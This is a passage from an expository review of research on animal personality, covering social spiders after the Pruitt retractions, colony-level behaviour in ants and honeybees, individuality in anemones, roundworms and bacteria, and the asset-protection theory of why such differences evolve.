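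At first, individuals differed strongly and consistently in boldness and fleeing. Within weeks these differences faded, and a spider's early behaviour did not predict its later behaviour. At the end of the study, fleeing was still moderately repeatable, but boldness was not. The time taken to capture prey was not repeatable at any stage.

A simple model shows how a trait can look stable in a short study and still disappear over time. Suppose that every two weeks a spider keeps, on average, 60% of its difference from the group's mean boldness. Scores from tests two weeks apart then have a correlation of 0.6, which falls to 0.36 (0.6²) after four weeks and about 0.13 after eight. By the ninth test, 16 weeks after the first, the correlation is less than 0.02, so the first score would barely help predict the ninth.

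Yet a single repeatability calculated from all nine tests would be about 0.27, the average correlation between pairs of tests. That is a respectable figure for animal behaviour, but readers could not tell from it that the boldest spiders in the first month were no bolder than the others in the fourth. Researchers can detect this only by comparing early tests with late ones, as Grinsted and colleagues did.

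In a statement from the University of Portsmouth (2025), Grinsted said the study raises the question of whether these spiders truly have personalities at all. The doubt is justified for boldness if "personality" means something that lasts for most of an animal's life. It is less justified for fleeing, which remained moderately repeatable.

The university suggests that the spiders' behaviour probably changed with their hunger and surroundings. Hunger is a doubtful explanation for the changes in boldness, because a week without food had no detectable effect on boldness in *S. sarasinorum*. However, the two species may differ, and four months of varying meals could have a different effect from a week of starvation. Growth and maturation are also plausible causes. Dumpling squid, too, became less consistent as they matured, although they became more consistent again as adults.

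### Who attacks the prey

The evidence against the idea that social spiders divide work by personality is more direct. *Hunger State and not Personality Determines Task Participation in a Spider Society* (Parthasarathy, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) studied the same species as the retracted 2013 paper. The researchers scored each spider's boldness and recorded which spiders attacked prey when fed and when starved. Hunger affected a spider's readiness to attack, but boldness did not predict it in either state, and the researchers found no sign that personality made some spiders specialise in hunting.

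The team also ran two control experiments, one in which the spiders could eat after each trial and one in which they could not. A hungry spider that catches prey and eats it may stay back the next time. If an experimenter takes the prey away after every trial, the same hungry spiders may keep attacking for days, and an observer who did not know how hungry they were could easily mistake them for specialists.

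The four-month experiment on *S. dumicola* supports this conclusion. If individuals do not differ consistently in how quickly they capture prey, there is no consistent difference for personality to explain. However, the researchers tested prey capture in groups, where one spider rushing at an insect changes the situation for the others, so a spider's time may depend as much on its companions as on itself. The result is good evidence that spiders in a working colony do not have fixed roles as hunters, but weaker evidence that they have no individual tendency to hunt.

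Boldness and aggression may still be related in *S. sarasinorum*. In one earlier study, spiders that reacted more aggressively to a prod also tended to recover faster from an air puff, but only when the researchers measured behaviour over a longer period. The prod itself might have affected the next boldness score. The 2026 experiment counts against this explanation, because spiders tested a minute after prodding were no bolder or shyer than the others. Even so, a link between two tests of defensive behaviour does not establish a division of labour.

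Two of Pruitt's main claims have therefore lost their support. The evidence for social niches in these spiders is gone, and the hypothesis needs a new test. Researchers have tested personality-based hunting in *S. sarasinorum* again, with a negative result. The evidence for short-term consistency in boldness never depended on Pruitt's data alone, because other laboratories have found it too.

### The wider field

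When the first retractions appeared, some researchers wrote on Twitter that the affair reflected a lack of rigour in research on animal behaviour, especially on animal personality. Dingemanse told Pennisi that calling the affair the death of the field was "a gross overstatement".

He was right about the basic finding that individual animals differ consistently. The eight papers in McMaster's findings date from 2013 to 2016, so they could not have affected the average in the 2009 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues. The research on trout, mollies and fruit flies came from other laboratories and does not use Pruitt's spider data. Not all of Pruitt's publications are suspect, either. Bolnick considered them sound if other people had collected the data, and Noa Pinter-Wollman, who had written almost 20 papers with Pruitt, concentrated her checks on data that Pruitt had collected or managed.

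The damage to research on social groups was more serious, partly because the false results changed how biologists interpreted real ones. For example, researchers tested *S. tentoriicola*, a relative that does not live permanently in groups, on five consecutive days. They found neither consistent boldness nor consistent differences in which spiders attacked prey. In 2015 they took this as support for the idea that permanently social spiders had evolved a division of labour by personality, since their less social relative lacked one. The retraction of the 2013 paper and the negative result of 2022 have largely removed this contrast. The simpler interpretation is that neither kind of spider divides work in this way.

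The affair also exposed a weakness in how biologists work together. Pruitt often supplied the data while junior colleagues helped design the experiments and analyzed the results, so the people who knew the data best had never seen the spiders tested. Reviewers could not have seen the tests either. It eventually helped that the data for the 2016 paper were public and that someone outside the collaboration examined them. Outside readers also caught the error in the molly data, which did not affect the main results. Dingemanse warned that close inspection will turn up something wrong in most data sets, including his own. It therefore matters how large an error is and whether the conclusion holds once it is corrected.

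Fraud by one researcher is a poor measure of how reliable the rest of the field is. The four-month experiment raises a concern about honest research too, because many studies of personality test each animal only a few times over a short period. If boldness commonly fades as it did in *S. dumicola*, such studies would still report real differences between individuals, but ones too brief to explain which animals survive longest or leave the most offspring. Grinsted and colleagues recommend repeating tests as animals grow up, to measure how long a difference lasts before using it to explain anything else.

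## Ant and honeybee colonies treated as single subjects

Biologists can compare ant colonies by counting the foragers that leave each nest on several days. If some colonies always send out many foragers and others always send out few, the colonies differ consistently, just as individual fish or spiders may. Biologists call such lasting differences in collective behaviour colony-level personality. Some of Pruitt's retracted papers compared whole spider colonies, but studies of ants and honeybees independently support the idea.

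Treating a colony as one subject also makes biological sense. Workers are sterile in most ant species, so natural selection acts on the colony, as Horna-Lowell, Neumann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Personality of ant colonies*. A colony reproduces by raising young queens and males that mate with those of other colonies, and the mated queens then found new colonies.

Researchers calculate repeatability in the usual way, with colonies in place of individuals. The sample size is the number of colonies, however many insects live in them.

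### Four nests from each colony

Rock ants (*Temnothorax rugatulus*) live in narrow gaps between rocks and wall them off with tiny stones. For *Temnothorax rugatulus ant colonies consistently vary in nest structure* (2017), DiRienzo and Dornhaus collected 18 colonies near Tucson, Arizona, and gave each one an identical gap between two glass slides and a supply of ceramic grains. After 12 days they photographed each nest, moved the ants to a new box and let them build again. The colonies built 70 nests, about half in boxes with a lid.

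For the area of the wall, the among-colony variance was 98,208 and the within-colony variance 92,331:

R = 98,208 / (98,208 + 92,331) ≈ 0.52

This is higher than the average of 0.37 for animal behaviour, but with 18 colonies the margin of error runs from 0.24 to 0.74. Repeatability was 0.48 for the amount of material, 0.33 for the space inside and 0.15 for the length of the wall. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because the edge of the slide limited wall length.

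These repeatabilities are adjusted for the lid and the numbers of workers and brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), so larger colonies building larger walls would not explain the result. Differences between the boxes would not explain it either, but the ants' earlier experience in the field might.

### Risk-prone and risk-averse colonies

Bengston and Dornhaus (2014), in *Be meek or be bold?*, looked for a behavioural syndrome in ant colonies of the same species. In the field, they measured how far foragers travelled. In the laboratory, they measured how much the ants moved when undisturbed, how much more they moved when an ant from another colony appeared, and whether they attacked it. They also counted the workers that came to familiar food and to unfamiliar food, such as canned tuna.

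Most of these measures were correlated, forming a behavioural syndrome. Colonies that Bengston and Dornhaus call risk-prone had few foragers out, but these travelled far, and the ants tended to attack intruders. In colonies they call risk-averse, many workers gathered at food close to the nest, and an intruder caused more commotion but less fighting. Activity in the undisturbed nest was not part of the syndrome. According to Dornhaus's web page *Individual differences*, the syndrome was independent of colony size, number of queens and amount of brood.

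Risk-prone colonies were more common in the north. In a follow-up study, *Latitudinal variation in behaviors linked to risk tolerance*, Bengston and Dornhaus (2015) compared 46 colonies from 12 sites across the western United States, 18 of them from the earlier study. Latitude accounted for 62% of the variation in the colonies' scores. The best predictors of behaviour were the share of suitable crevices that ants already occupied and how closely the colonies clustered together, with colonies taking more risks where nest sites were scarce. Climate-related factors such as soil moisture, shade and nest temperature did not help to predict behaviour.

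This is weaker evidence against climate than it may seem. The measurements at each site come from a single July and show little about its winters. Competition for crevices also increased steadily towards the north, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changes with latitude. Because all the colonies at a site shared the same environmental measurements, the effective sample size is closer to 12, the number of sites, than to 46, the number of colonies.

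A correlation across a continent may also be weak or absent within any one place. The 2015 study had only about four colonies per site, too few to test this. Bengston (2018), in *Life-history and behavioral trait covariation across 3 years in Temnothorax ants*, followed two populations for three years. The more risk-tolerant population grew faster and put more energy into reproduction, but this pattern was weaker among colonies within each population. Any two traits that differ between two populations will appear to be linked, so the weaker pattern within populations is more informative.

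Colonies of *Temnothorax nylanderi*, a related European species, seem to either fight or leave. Scharf, Modlmeier and colleagues (2012) found in *Characterizing the Collective Personality of Ant Societies* that colonies that reacted mildly to intruders were more likely to move to a new nest.

### Honeybees and winter survival

In the best-known honeybee study, Wray, Mattila and Seeley (2011) tested a wide range of collective behaviours and found that colonies differed consistently in foraging, defence and undertaking (removing dead bees from the hive). Pinter-Wollman (2012) notes that all three were correlated, so the colonies had a behavioural syndrome.

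The study also linked colonies' behaviour to their productivity and their survival through the winter, according to Jandt, Bengston and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural syndromes and social insects*. (Pruitt was one of this review's seven authors and some of its examples are his spiders, but its evidence on ants and honeybees comes from other researchers.)

The link to survival suggests that natural selection could act on the differences. But a populous, healthy colony is likely to forage more, defend itself better, clear out its dead faster and survive the winter, so behaviour could predict survival without contributing to it. Researchers could test this by giving colonies equal numbers of bees in autumn and seeing whether their earlier behaviour still predicted which ones survived.

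### Harvester ants on dry days

Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford University, has studied one population of red harvester ants (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*) in New Mexico since the 1980s. Foragers lose water while collecting seeds in the desert sun, but the ants also get their water from the fats in those seeds. On dry days some colonies forage much less, which saves water but brings in less food.

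Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, asked whether the same colonies reduce foraging on dry days year after year. In August of five years between 2016 and 2021, they counted the foragers passing a line near each nest in 30 seconds, on 7 to 11 days a year. They compared each colony's counts on the driest and most humid days. Of 93 colonies observed in at least two years, 35 (38%) reduced foraging by at least 20% on dry days in most of their years, and another 22 did so rarely or never.

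These numbers are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because chance could produce something similar. A colony qualified if it reduced foraging in both of two years, in two of three, or in three of four or five. Suppose every colony had a 50% chance of reducing foraging each year, whatever it had done before. Given how many years the team observed each colony, about 33 of the 93 would qualify. If the chance were 30%, only about 12 would. The true chance differed from year to year, and colonies generally tended to forage less on dry days in only three of the five years. A colony could therefore look consistent because of which years the team observed it.

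The team's second measure avoids that problem by comparing each colony with the median colony of the same year. About half of all colonies fall on each side of the median, so about 33 would again qualify by chance, and 27 did. Neither count is good evidence of lasting differences between colonies.

Other results are more persuasive. In a statistical model of all the daily counts, colonies differed in how strongly they responded to humidity, even among those the team had put in the same category, although the support was modest (p = 0.037). *The physiology of forager hydration and variation among harvester ant colonies* (Friedman, Greene and Gordon, 2019) also reports that foragers from colonies that reduce foraging on dry days lose water and coordination faster in dry air. That would be surprising if chance alone had determined each colony's category.

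The evidence for differences in overall foraging is stronger. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, ran 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years and found clear differences between colonies in how many foragers returned per second. Some colonies with low averages had many foragers out on certain days, so a shortage of ants does not fully explain those averages. However, only five of the colonies were tested in more than one year.

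### How workers produce a colony's behaviour

Jandt and colleagues describe several ways in which colonies can come to differ.

The simplest explanation for differences between colonies is that their average workers differ. In Argentine ants, for example, the average aggression of the workers predicts how a group responds to ants of a competing species, according to Horna-Lowell and colleagues. The same explanation may apply to how harvester ant colonies respond to dry air, because foragers from the same colony tend to stop working at about the same level of dryness.

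Colonies with the same average can still behave differently if they have a different mix of workers. Suppose ants score from 0 to 10 for aggression and only those scoring 7 or more attack an intruder. If every ant in a colony scores 5, none will attack. If half score 1 and half score 9, the average is still 5, but half the colony will attack. In one desert ant species, groups that mixed large and small workers dug longer and better-connected tunnels than researchers expected from the contribution of each size. According to *A Multiscale Review of Behavioral Variation in Collective Foraging Behavior*, a honeybee colony with more genetic diversity is more likely to include the rare bees that scout for new food.

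A few workers may also have a large effect on how a colony behaves. Jandt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small number of aggressive bees made a whole honeybee colony aggressive, because they were the ones that responded to a threat. Such a colony would stay aggressive over the years only if it kept producing aggressive bees to replace those that died.

Finally, colonies may differ in how their workers affect one another. A harvester ant waiting inside the nest is more likely to leave when it meets foragers coming back with seeds. In the model that Gordon's team used in 2013, the rate at which ants leave changes from moment to moment:

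new rate = old rate − *q* × (ants that just left) + *c* × (ants that just returned with food)

The rate never falls below a small minimum. *q* was fixed at 0.05, and *c* measures how strongly each returning ant stimulates others to go. If *c* is also 0.05, one ant leaves for each one that returns, and foraging holds steady. If *c* is 0.04, only 0.8 ants leave for each one that returns, and after five rounds of trips the flow falls to about a third of its starting level (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If *c* is 0.06, the flow rises to about 2.5 times its starting level after five rounds, provided enough ants are available. Small differences in *c* could therefore produce large differences between colonies, and a researcher could not measure *c* by testing one ant alone.

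To estimate *c* in real colonies, the team caught all the returning foragers for three minutes and counted the ants that continued to leave. *c* rose with humidity but did not differ detectably between colonies, even though their foraging rates did. Five or six trials per colony could have been too few to detect small differences in *c*, which, according to the model, may be enough to produce different foraging rates. Horna-Lowell and colleagues conclude that nobody has investigated how interactions between workers make a colony's behaviour consistent.

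Because interactions matter, Jandt and colleagues warn against measuring a colony's aggression by testing a few workers in pairs and adding up the scores. They recommend letting whole colonies compete for food or a nest site.

The editorial *Context-Dependent Plasticity in Social Species* describes an argument by Japyassú and colleagues that self-organised systems such as an isolated ant trail are too simple to have a personality. This argument is less convincing for whole colonies, which forage, build, fight and raise young, and are therefore considerably more complex than a trail.

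### What else could make a colony consistent

A colony may behave consistently because of its size, its queen or its nest. Size is the easiest of these to account for. If 5% of the ants in every colony forage, a colony of 10,000 will have 500 foragers and a colony of 2,000 will have 100. The larger colony will have more foragers in every test, even though the ants in both colonies behave the same way.

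In *Colony specificity and starvation-driven changes in activity patterns* (2022), researchers avoided this problem by giving colonies of the red ant *Myrmica rubra* equal numbers of queens, workers and larvae. The colonies that were most active when well fed were still the most active when starving and when food returned. This also tested consistency across contexts better than the study of hungry and fed spiders, because the same colonies went through every condition.

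Three of the ant studies dealt with these problems in different ways:

| Behaviour | Length of study | Did new workers replace the old? | Colony size | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest building in rock ants | About 7 weeks | Probably few | Included in the analysis | Identical boxes |
| Activity in red ants | Several days | No | Made equal | Laboratory nests |
| Foraging on dry days in harvester ants | 2 to 5 years | Yes | Each colony compared with itself | Natural nests |

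In a short study, the same workers are present throughout, so a colony may be consistent only because its members are. Harvester ant workers live for about a year but their colonies live for 20 to 30, so any difference between colonies that lasts several years must survive the replacement of the entire workforce. Few studies are long enough to show this. Bockoven, Wilder and Eubanks (2015), in *Intraspecific Variation among Social Insect Colonies*, found lasting differences in foraging between fire ant colonies, but knew of only a few other studies that had followed such differences for more than a few weeks.

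A colony's queen usually stays the same while its workers change. A harvester ant colony has one queen for its whole life, so each year's workers are daughters of the same mother and may resemble the previous year's for that reason. The colony's behaviour is still consistent, but the cause may be inheritance rather than the colony's organisation. None of the three studies in the table replaced queens. Honeybees would suit such an experiment because beekeepers routinely replace queens and summer workers live for only a few weeks. Researchers could swap the queens of two colonies. Each colony would gradually take on the other's behaviour if that behaviour depended on the queen's genes, and would keep its own if it depended on the hive.

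The nest site is the hardest explanation to rule out in the field. The review *Regulation of Ant Foraging* notes that group personality may come from outside factors that differ consistently between colonies, and the nest site could be one of them. Part of what looks like a colony's personality may therefore come from its location, which is the pseudo-repeatability that Wilson describes for animals in rich and poor patches. Gordon's team found that the colonies that reduced foraging on dry days were scattered across the study area, so local differences in humidity or soil are an unlikely explanation.

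The structure of each nest could still affect how its colony behaves. Gordon (2025), in *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity*, examines the chamber just inside the entrance, where outgoing foragers meet returning ones. If a narrow chamber leads to more meetings, two colonies with identical ants could forage at different rates. But the ants build the chamber themselves, and the rock ant experiment shows that colonies given the same space and materials can build differently. A nest may therefore be both a cause and a result of its colony's behaviour.

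## Sea anemones, worms and bacteria

Octopuses, fish, insects and spiders all have brains. Researchers have also looked for consistent differences in behaviour between individuals in sea anemones, which have a nerve net but no brain, in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which usually has 302 neurons, and in bacteria, which have no neurons.

### Anemones in tide pools

The beadlet anemone (*Actinia equina*) lives attached to rocks on the shore. When disturbed, it pulls in its tentacles and cannot feed or fight until it opens again. Briffa and Greenaway (2011), in *High In Situ Repeatability of Behaviour Indicates Animal Personality*, timed this startle response, much as spider researchers time how long a spider stays huddled after a puff of air.

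They worked at low tide on two shores in south-west England. For each test, they filled a syringe with water from the anemone's own pool, squirted it at the centre of the animal from two centimetres away, and timed how long the anemone took to reopen fully. They tested each anemone three times over about three weeks. To find the same animals again, they marked the rock beside each one with nail varnish and took photographs. They started with 70 anemones but could not find five again, which left 65.

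The among-individual variance was about 30,191 and the within-individual variance 5,865, with times in seconds:

R = 30,191 / (30,191 + 5,865) ≈ 0.84

This is more than twice the average for animal behaviour. Measured by standard deviation, the anemones' averages typically differed from the overall average by almost three minutes, while a single anemone's times typically varied by little more than one minute. Larger anemones tended to stay closed for longer, but size accounted for only about 7% of the differences.

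At Wembury, one of the shores, Briffa and Greenaway also measured the water temperature beside each of 36 anemones after every test. Anemones in warmer water reopened slightly sooner. R was 0.90 after adjusting for temperature, but this figure covers only the Wembury animals, so the rise from 0.84 does not mean that temperature had been hiding some of the consistency.

Briffa and Greenaway also report an R of 0.62 when they left the effect of temperature in the calculation. This looks too low, because temperature accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in their analysis, and the formula they describe gives about 0.89 when applied to their published numbers.

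The bigger problem is that the anemones stayed in the same place for all three tests. If one lived in a sheltered corner with plenty of prey and another where waves hit it at every tide, each would face the same conditions every time. Briffa and Greenaway acknowledge that currents, waves, food, predators and position in the pool could all have contributed to the high repeatability. They may also have selected the least mobile anemones, since they could only use those they found again in the same place.

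The temperature measurements do little to rule this out. The anemones' average temperatures differed by only about 1°C, so even a strong effect of temperature would have been hard to detect, and temperature is a poor indicator of waves or prey.

In most animals, biologists would want to exclude differences caused by the surroundings. Briffa and Greenaway think the case for this is less clear in an animal that may spend much of its life in one spot. Wilson similarly argues that it is legitimate to estimate repeatability for either the real landscape or a hypothetical uniform one. The 0.84 is a good estimate of repeatability for anemones in their own pools. To learn whether the anemones themselves differ, researchers could move them into identical tanks, or swap them between pools and see whether each kept its old reopening time.

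Briffa and Greenaway suggest that personality may be especially pronounced in animals with simple nervous systems, which may be less able to adjust their behaviour. The contrast between their sea anemones and the gloomy octopus, whose responses were almost unrelated from one test day to the next, fits this idea, but these are only two species in very different tests. The 2009 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues offers some further support. Invertebrates and vertebrates did not differ clearly overall, but Briffa and Greenaway point out that invertebrates were more repeatable in behaviours other than courtship. However, those invertebrates were all arthropods, such as insects and spiders, which have brains, so the comparison is a poor guide to animals with only a nerve net.

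### Roundworms followed through development

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long as an adult. Most are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, so researchers can easily raise large numbers of genetically identical worms. They can also keep each worm alone from hatching, which avoids the problem of different surroundings that arose with the anemones.

Shay Stern, Christoph Kirst and Cori Bargmann published the main study of individuality in these worms in 2017. They built a camera system that filmed single worms throughout their development, which takes about 50 hours, according to Rockefeller University's *Scientists shed light on biological roots of individuality*. On food, a worm alternates between roaming, when it moves forward quickly, and dwelling, when it moves slowly and turns often. The researchers measured how much of its time each worm spent roaming.

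Most worms' roaming rose and fell at the same stages of development, even though they had no contact with one another. Some, however, roamed more than the others at every stage, or less at every stage. These worms kept their rank while the population's roaming changed, as a personality trait requires.

The researchers then tested mutants that lacked particular neuromodulators, chemicals that neurons release to change how other neurons respond. One of these, serotonin, makes worms dwell more and roam less. Flavell, Oren-Suissa and Stern (2025), in *Sources of behavioral variability in C. elegans*, report that worms that couldn't make serotonin or lacked one of its receptors were less consistent in their roaming. Other mutations made worms differ more in roaming speed but not in time spent roaming.

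Rockefeller University's account goes further, saying that all the worms without serotonin foraged in the same way at the same time, which is probably an exaggeration. Flavell and colleagues note that, in later work, worms without serotonin became more consistent if they had starved early in life. The mutation therefore does not completely eliminate individuality.

Serotonin's role in individuality is also unclear. The mutants show that lasting differences in roaming partly depend on serotonin, but they don't show that worms that roam a lot have less of it than worms that stay put. Its effect also varies between behaviours. In fruit flies, reducing serotonin made individuals more consistent in their preference for light or dark but less consistent in their preference for smells.

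Ali Nasser, Harel and colleagues (2023), in *Early-life experience reorganizes neuromodulatory regulation of stage-specific behavioral responses and individuality dimensions*, used the same camera system on 456 worms without these mutations. They starved most of the worms for one to four days after hatching and then filmed all of them until 16 hours into adulthood. They divided development into 50 periods, ranked the worms by how much they roamed in each, and used principal components analysis to look for patterns in how the ranks changed.

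The first component, which explained the most variation, separated worms that roamed more than others throughout development from those that roamed less. The analysis therefore recovered the consistent differences found in 2017 without being set up to look for them. The second component described worms that switched once, about halfway through development, between roaming more than the others and roaming less. The third described worms that switched twice.

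Ali Nasser and colleagues interpret these patterns as separate dimensions of individuality, but gradual drift could also produce them. If worms' ranks are more similar between adjacent periods than between distant ones, principal components analysis will typically give a first component with no switch, a second with one and a third with two. The researchers compared their results with randomly shuffled ranks, but shuffling also removes drift. The first component is therefore good evidence of lasting differences, while the other two may show only that many worms change slowly.

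In *Mapping the developmental structure of stereotyped and individual-unique behavioral spaces*, Harel, Ali Nasser and Stern (2024) extended this work to about 2,200 worms and analysed their body postures, not only their roaming. They too found some worms that departed from the common pattern of behaviour.

### Bacteria that tumble more than their clones

Many bacteria swim by rotating long filaments called flagella. *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella* alternate between runs, in which they swim roughly straight, and tumbles, in which they turn in a random direction. A cell tumbles less when conditions are improving, for example when it is swimming towards food, so it keeps going in that direction. A cell's tumble bias is the share of time it spends tumbling.

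In 1976, John Spudich and Daniel Koshland tested whether genetically identical bacteria all swim alike. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella* with a chemical attractant and recorded how single cells responded under a flashing light. *Non-Genetic Diversity in Chemosensing and Chemotactic Behavior* (Moore, Kamino and Emonet, 2021) reports that the cells differed by more than new mutations could explain. Koshland also tethered bacteria to glass by their flagella, so that they could only spin, and gave them an attractant. Some clones spun for twice as long as others, according to the New York Times (2008).

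The 1976 differences were persistent as well as large, according to Quanta Magazine's *Bacterial Clones Show Surprising Individuality* (2019). A bacterium's life, from one cell division to the next, often lasts less than an hour, and a cell could plausibly keep the same swimming habits throughout. Moore and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a cell might have the same tumble bias all its life or might change between birth and division. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, another review, reports that *E. coli* cells differ from one another and that each cell also changes over time. These two kinds of variation correspond to the two variances in the formula for repeatability.

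### How a few molecules make a habit

A bacterium has no neurons, but a chain of proteins connects its senses to its flagella. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached makes the flagellar motors reverse, and the cell tumbles. An attractant switches the enzyme off, so the cell tumbles less. Two more proteins, CheR and CheB, then slowly reset the receptors. CheR makes them more active, and CheB makes them less active. The balance between these two proteins largely determines how much a cell tumbles when its surroundings aren't changing.

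A cell has far fewer copies of CheR and CheB than of the receptors, and small numbers vary more in relative terms. If cells make copies independently and at random, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. Cells would then typically differ from an average of 10,000 copies by 100, or 1%, and from an average of 100 copies by 10, or 10%. Real cells vary more than this because they make proteins in bursts.

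The biophysicist Michael Elowitz and his colleagues demonstrated this randomness in 2002. They gave *E. coli* one gene for a yellow fluorescent protein and one for a cyan protein, both regulated in the same way. The ratio of yellow to cyan varied from cell to cell. Differences in food or condition alone would have made both colours brighter or dimmer together, leaving the ratio unchanged.

Cell division adds another source of chance. If a cell has 100 copies of a protein and each is equally likely to end up in either daughter, each daughter gets 50 on average, but about 6% of divisions produce a split of 60 to 40 or more uneven. If one cell has 60 copies of CheR and 45 of CheB, and another has 45 and 60, their ratios of CheR to CheB are 1.33 and 0.75. Moore and colleagues explain that the receptors' activity is extremely sensitive to this ratio, so a moderate difference in numbers can cause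 a large difference in tumbling.

Chance alone does not make a habit, since random events usually average out over time. It matters how long the effect of each event lasts:

| Source of chance | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|
| Single reactions that reset the receptors | Tens of seconds |
| Receptors in a cluster switching together | Up to hundreds of seconds |
| Uneven division of proteins between daughters | Probably much of a cell's life |
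| Bursts of activity in the genes for swimming | Several generations |

A researcher who watched each cell for 30 seconds might therefore mistake a passing fluctuation for a lasting difference. The number of protein molecules changes much more slowly, because a cell alters it only by making new copies, breaking down old ones or dividing. Some bursts of gene activity continue after the cell divides, so a bacterium and its descendants may behave alike for a while without sharing any special gene.

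There is also direct evidence for this explanation. *Direct Correlation between Motile Behavior and Protein Abundance in Single Cells* relates the tumbling of individual *E. coli* to the amount of protein in those cells. The researchers observed the bacteria in a liquid in which their swimming stays constant for more than an hour, so growth and new protein did not confuse the comparison. Moore and colleagues describe another experiment, in which cells that tumbled 1% of the time climbed towards an attractant much faster than cells that tumbled 20% of the time. When the experimenters changed the amount of CheR, tumbling and climbing speed changed too, which is good evidence that the protein is a cause.

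In *Bacterial maze runners reveal hidden diversity in chemotactic performance* (2019), Salek, Carrara and colleagues raced cloned *E. coli* through a microscopic maze, in which the cells had to choose the direction with more attractant at each junction. Some advanced much further than others. Luck alone would spread identical cells out in such a maze, so the researchers combined the races with a mathematical model before concluding that the cells differed in ability.

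### Phenotypes, individuality and personality

Briffa and Greenaway put "animal personality" in the title of their anemone study. The roundworm researchers prefer "individuality". People who study single cells tend to use "phenotypes" or "phenotypic heterogeneity". A phenotype is any observable characteristic, however brief, so the term implies less than "personality" or "individuality". But The New York Times wrote about the quirks of *E. coli*'s "personality".

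Recent work follows the same pattern. *Unraveling phenotypic variation in multiscale behavioral dynamics* (2026) finds that run speed is one of the main ways in which individual cells differ, and calls these differences "behavioral phenotypes". *Community First Theory*, also from 2026, uses "phenotypes" for the swimming patterns of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism much larger than a bacterium. The study followed seven families, each from one founder to eight cells. Some daughters moved much as their parent had, while others moved very differently, even from their own sisters. A cell's way of moving can therefore survive division in this organism, but often does not.

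Some single-cell studies cannot separate differences due to chance from differences due to genes. The swimming algae in *Intrinsic cell-to-cell variance from experimental single-cell motility data* (2024), for example, came from several colonies and were genetically mixed. Their differences may be real and lasting, but they are not evidence of the kind of individuality that Spudich and Koshland found in clones.

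The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* would be a good subject for such research. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and can grow to 900 square centimetres. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, a piece cut from it reorganises into an independent clone within minutes. Researchers could cut one slime mould into many pieces, test each repeatedly, and see whether they kept the original's habits or developed their own.

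Consistent individual differences do not require a brain or even neurons, since bacteria show them. Some critics think calling such differences personality trivialises the word.

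## Why consistent differences between individuals evolve

An uneven split of proteins can explain why one bacterium tumbles more than its sister, and chance differences in neural wiring can explain why one fly walks a straighter path than another. Neither explains why natural selection leaves such differences in place. We would expect selection to favour animals that adjust their behaviour to the situation, such as fish that are bold when the pond is safe and shy when a pike is near, because an animal that is always bold will sometimes be bold when it is dangerous.

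*The behavioural ecology of personality* (Dall, Houston and McNamara, 2004) examined whether lasting differences in aggressiveness, shyness, sociability and activity could be adaptive. A full explanation has to show both why a bold animal stays bold if flexible behaviour is best, and why selection hasn't removed other levels of boldness if one level works better than the rest. Several popular explanations account for only one of these.

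### Animals with more to lose

In 2007 the theoretical biologist Max Wolf and three colleagues proposed an answer to both. They built on the principle of asset protection, under which an animal should take fewer risks the more offspring it can still expect to have.

Suppose that feeding in the open brings an animal one extra offspring straight away but adds 0.1 to its chance of dying. If the animal expects *V* more offspring in the future, the danger costs it 0.1 × *V* of them on average. The risk therefore pays if

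1 > 0.1 × *V*, that is, if *V* < 10

An animal that expects 5 more offspring gives up 0.5 to gain 1, so it should be bold. One that expects 15 gives up 1.5 to gain 1, so it should be shy. The same reasoning applies to fights and other dangers, so an animal with poor prospects should take risks in all of them for as long as its prospects stay poor. Its behaviour will look rigid, even though it is making the best choice for its circumstances each time.

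For this to work, animals must differ in their prospects. *Adaptive Individual Differences* (Wolf, 2009), a thesis that reprints the 2007 paper, presents a model in which animals live for two years and can breed at the end of each. An animal can explore thoroughly, which improves its chance of a good feeding site in the second year but means fewer offspring in the first, or it can explore superficially and breed at once. Good sites become crowded as more animals find them, so thorough exploration is less beneficial the more common it is.

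The population settles where both strategies produce one offspring per lifetime, which is enough to replace the parent because animals in the basic model reproduce without mating. Superficial explorers average half an offspring each year. Thorough explorers have none in the first year and one in the second. Animals that explore at an intermediate intensity have fewer offspring, because even moderate exploration greatly reduces first-year breeding. With Wolf's standard settings, those exploring at half intensity have about 0.96 offspring.

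Between the two breeding seasons, each animal meets a predator while feeding. Being bold adds 0.1 offspring in the second year but carries a 10% risk of dying before then. A thorough explorer can expect 0.9 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.99 offspring in the second year if it is bold, and 1 if it is shy. A superficial explorer can expect 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.54 if it is bold, and 0.5 if it is shy. (These calculations leave out the predator's small effect on crowding.) So the superficial explorer should be bold and the thorough explorer shy.

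Wolf and his colleagues also simulated fights over resources. Boldness and aggression could evolve separately, but superficial explorers became both bold and aggressive, and thorough explorers became neither. When many genes of small effect controlled each trait, the animals varied continuously instead of forming two types, and the correlation between boldness and aggression averaged 0.65.

With a 10% risk of death, however, the two types behave differently towards the predator only if the reward is between about 0.056 and 0.111 offspring. Every animal should be shy when the reward is smaller and bold when it is larger. Asset protection is therefore a poor explanation for differences in behaviour when the reward is either hardly worth the danger or well worth it for everyone.

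### Whether the differences would last

*Nature* published two critiques of the 2007 paper, with replies, and Wolf's thesis reprints them all. Richard McElreath and colleagues argued that asset protection tends to make animals more alike over time, because bold animals that survive collect rewards and then have more to lose.

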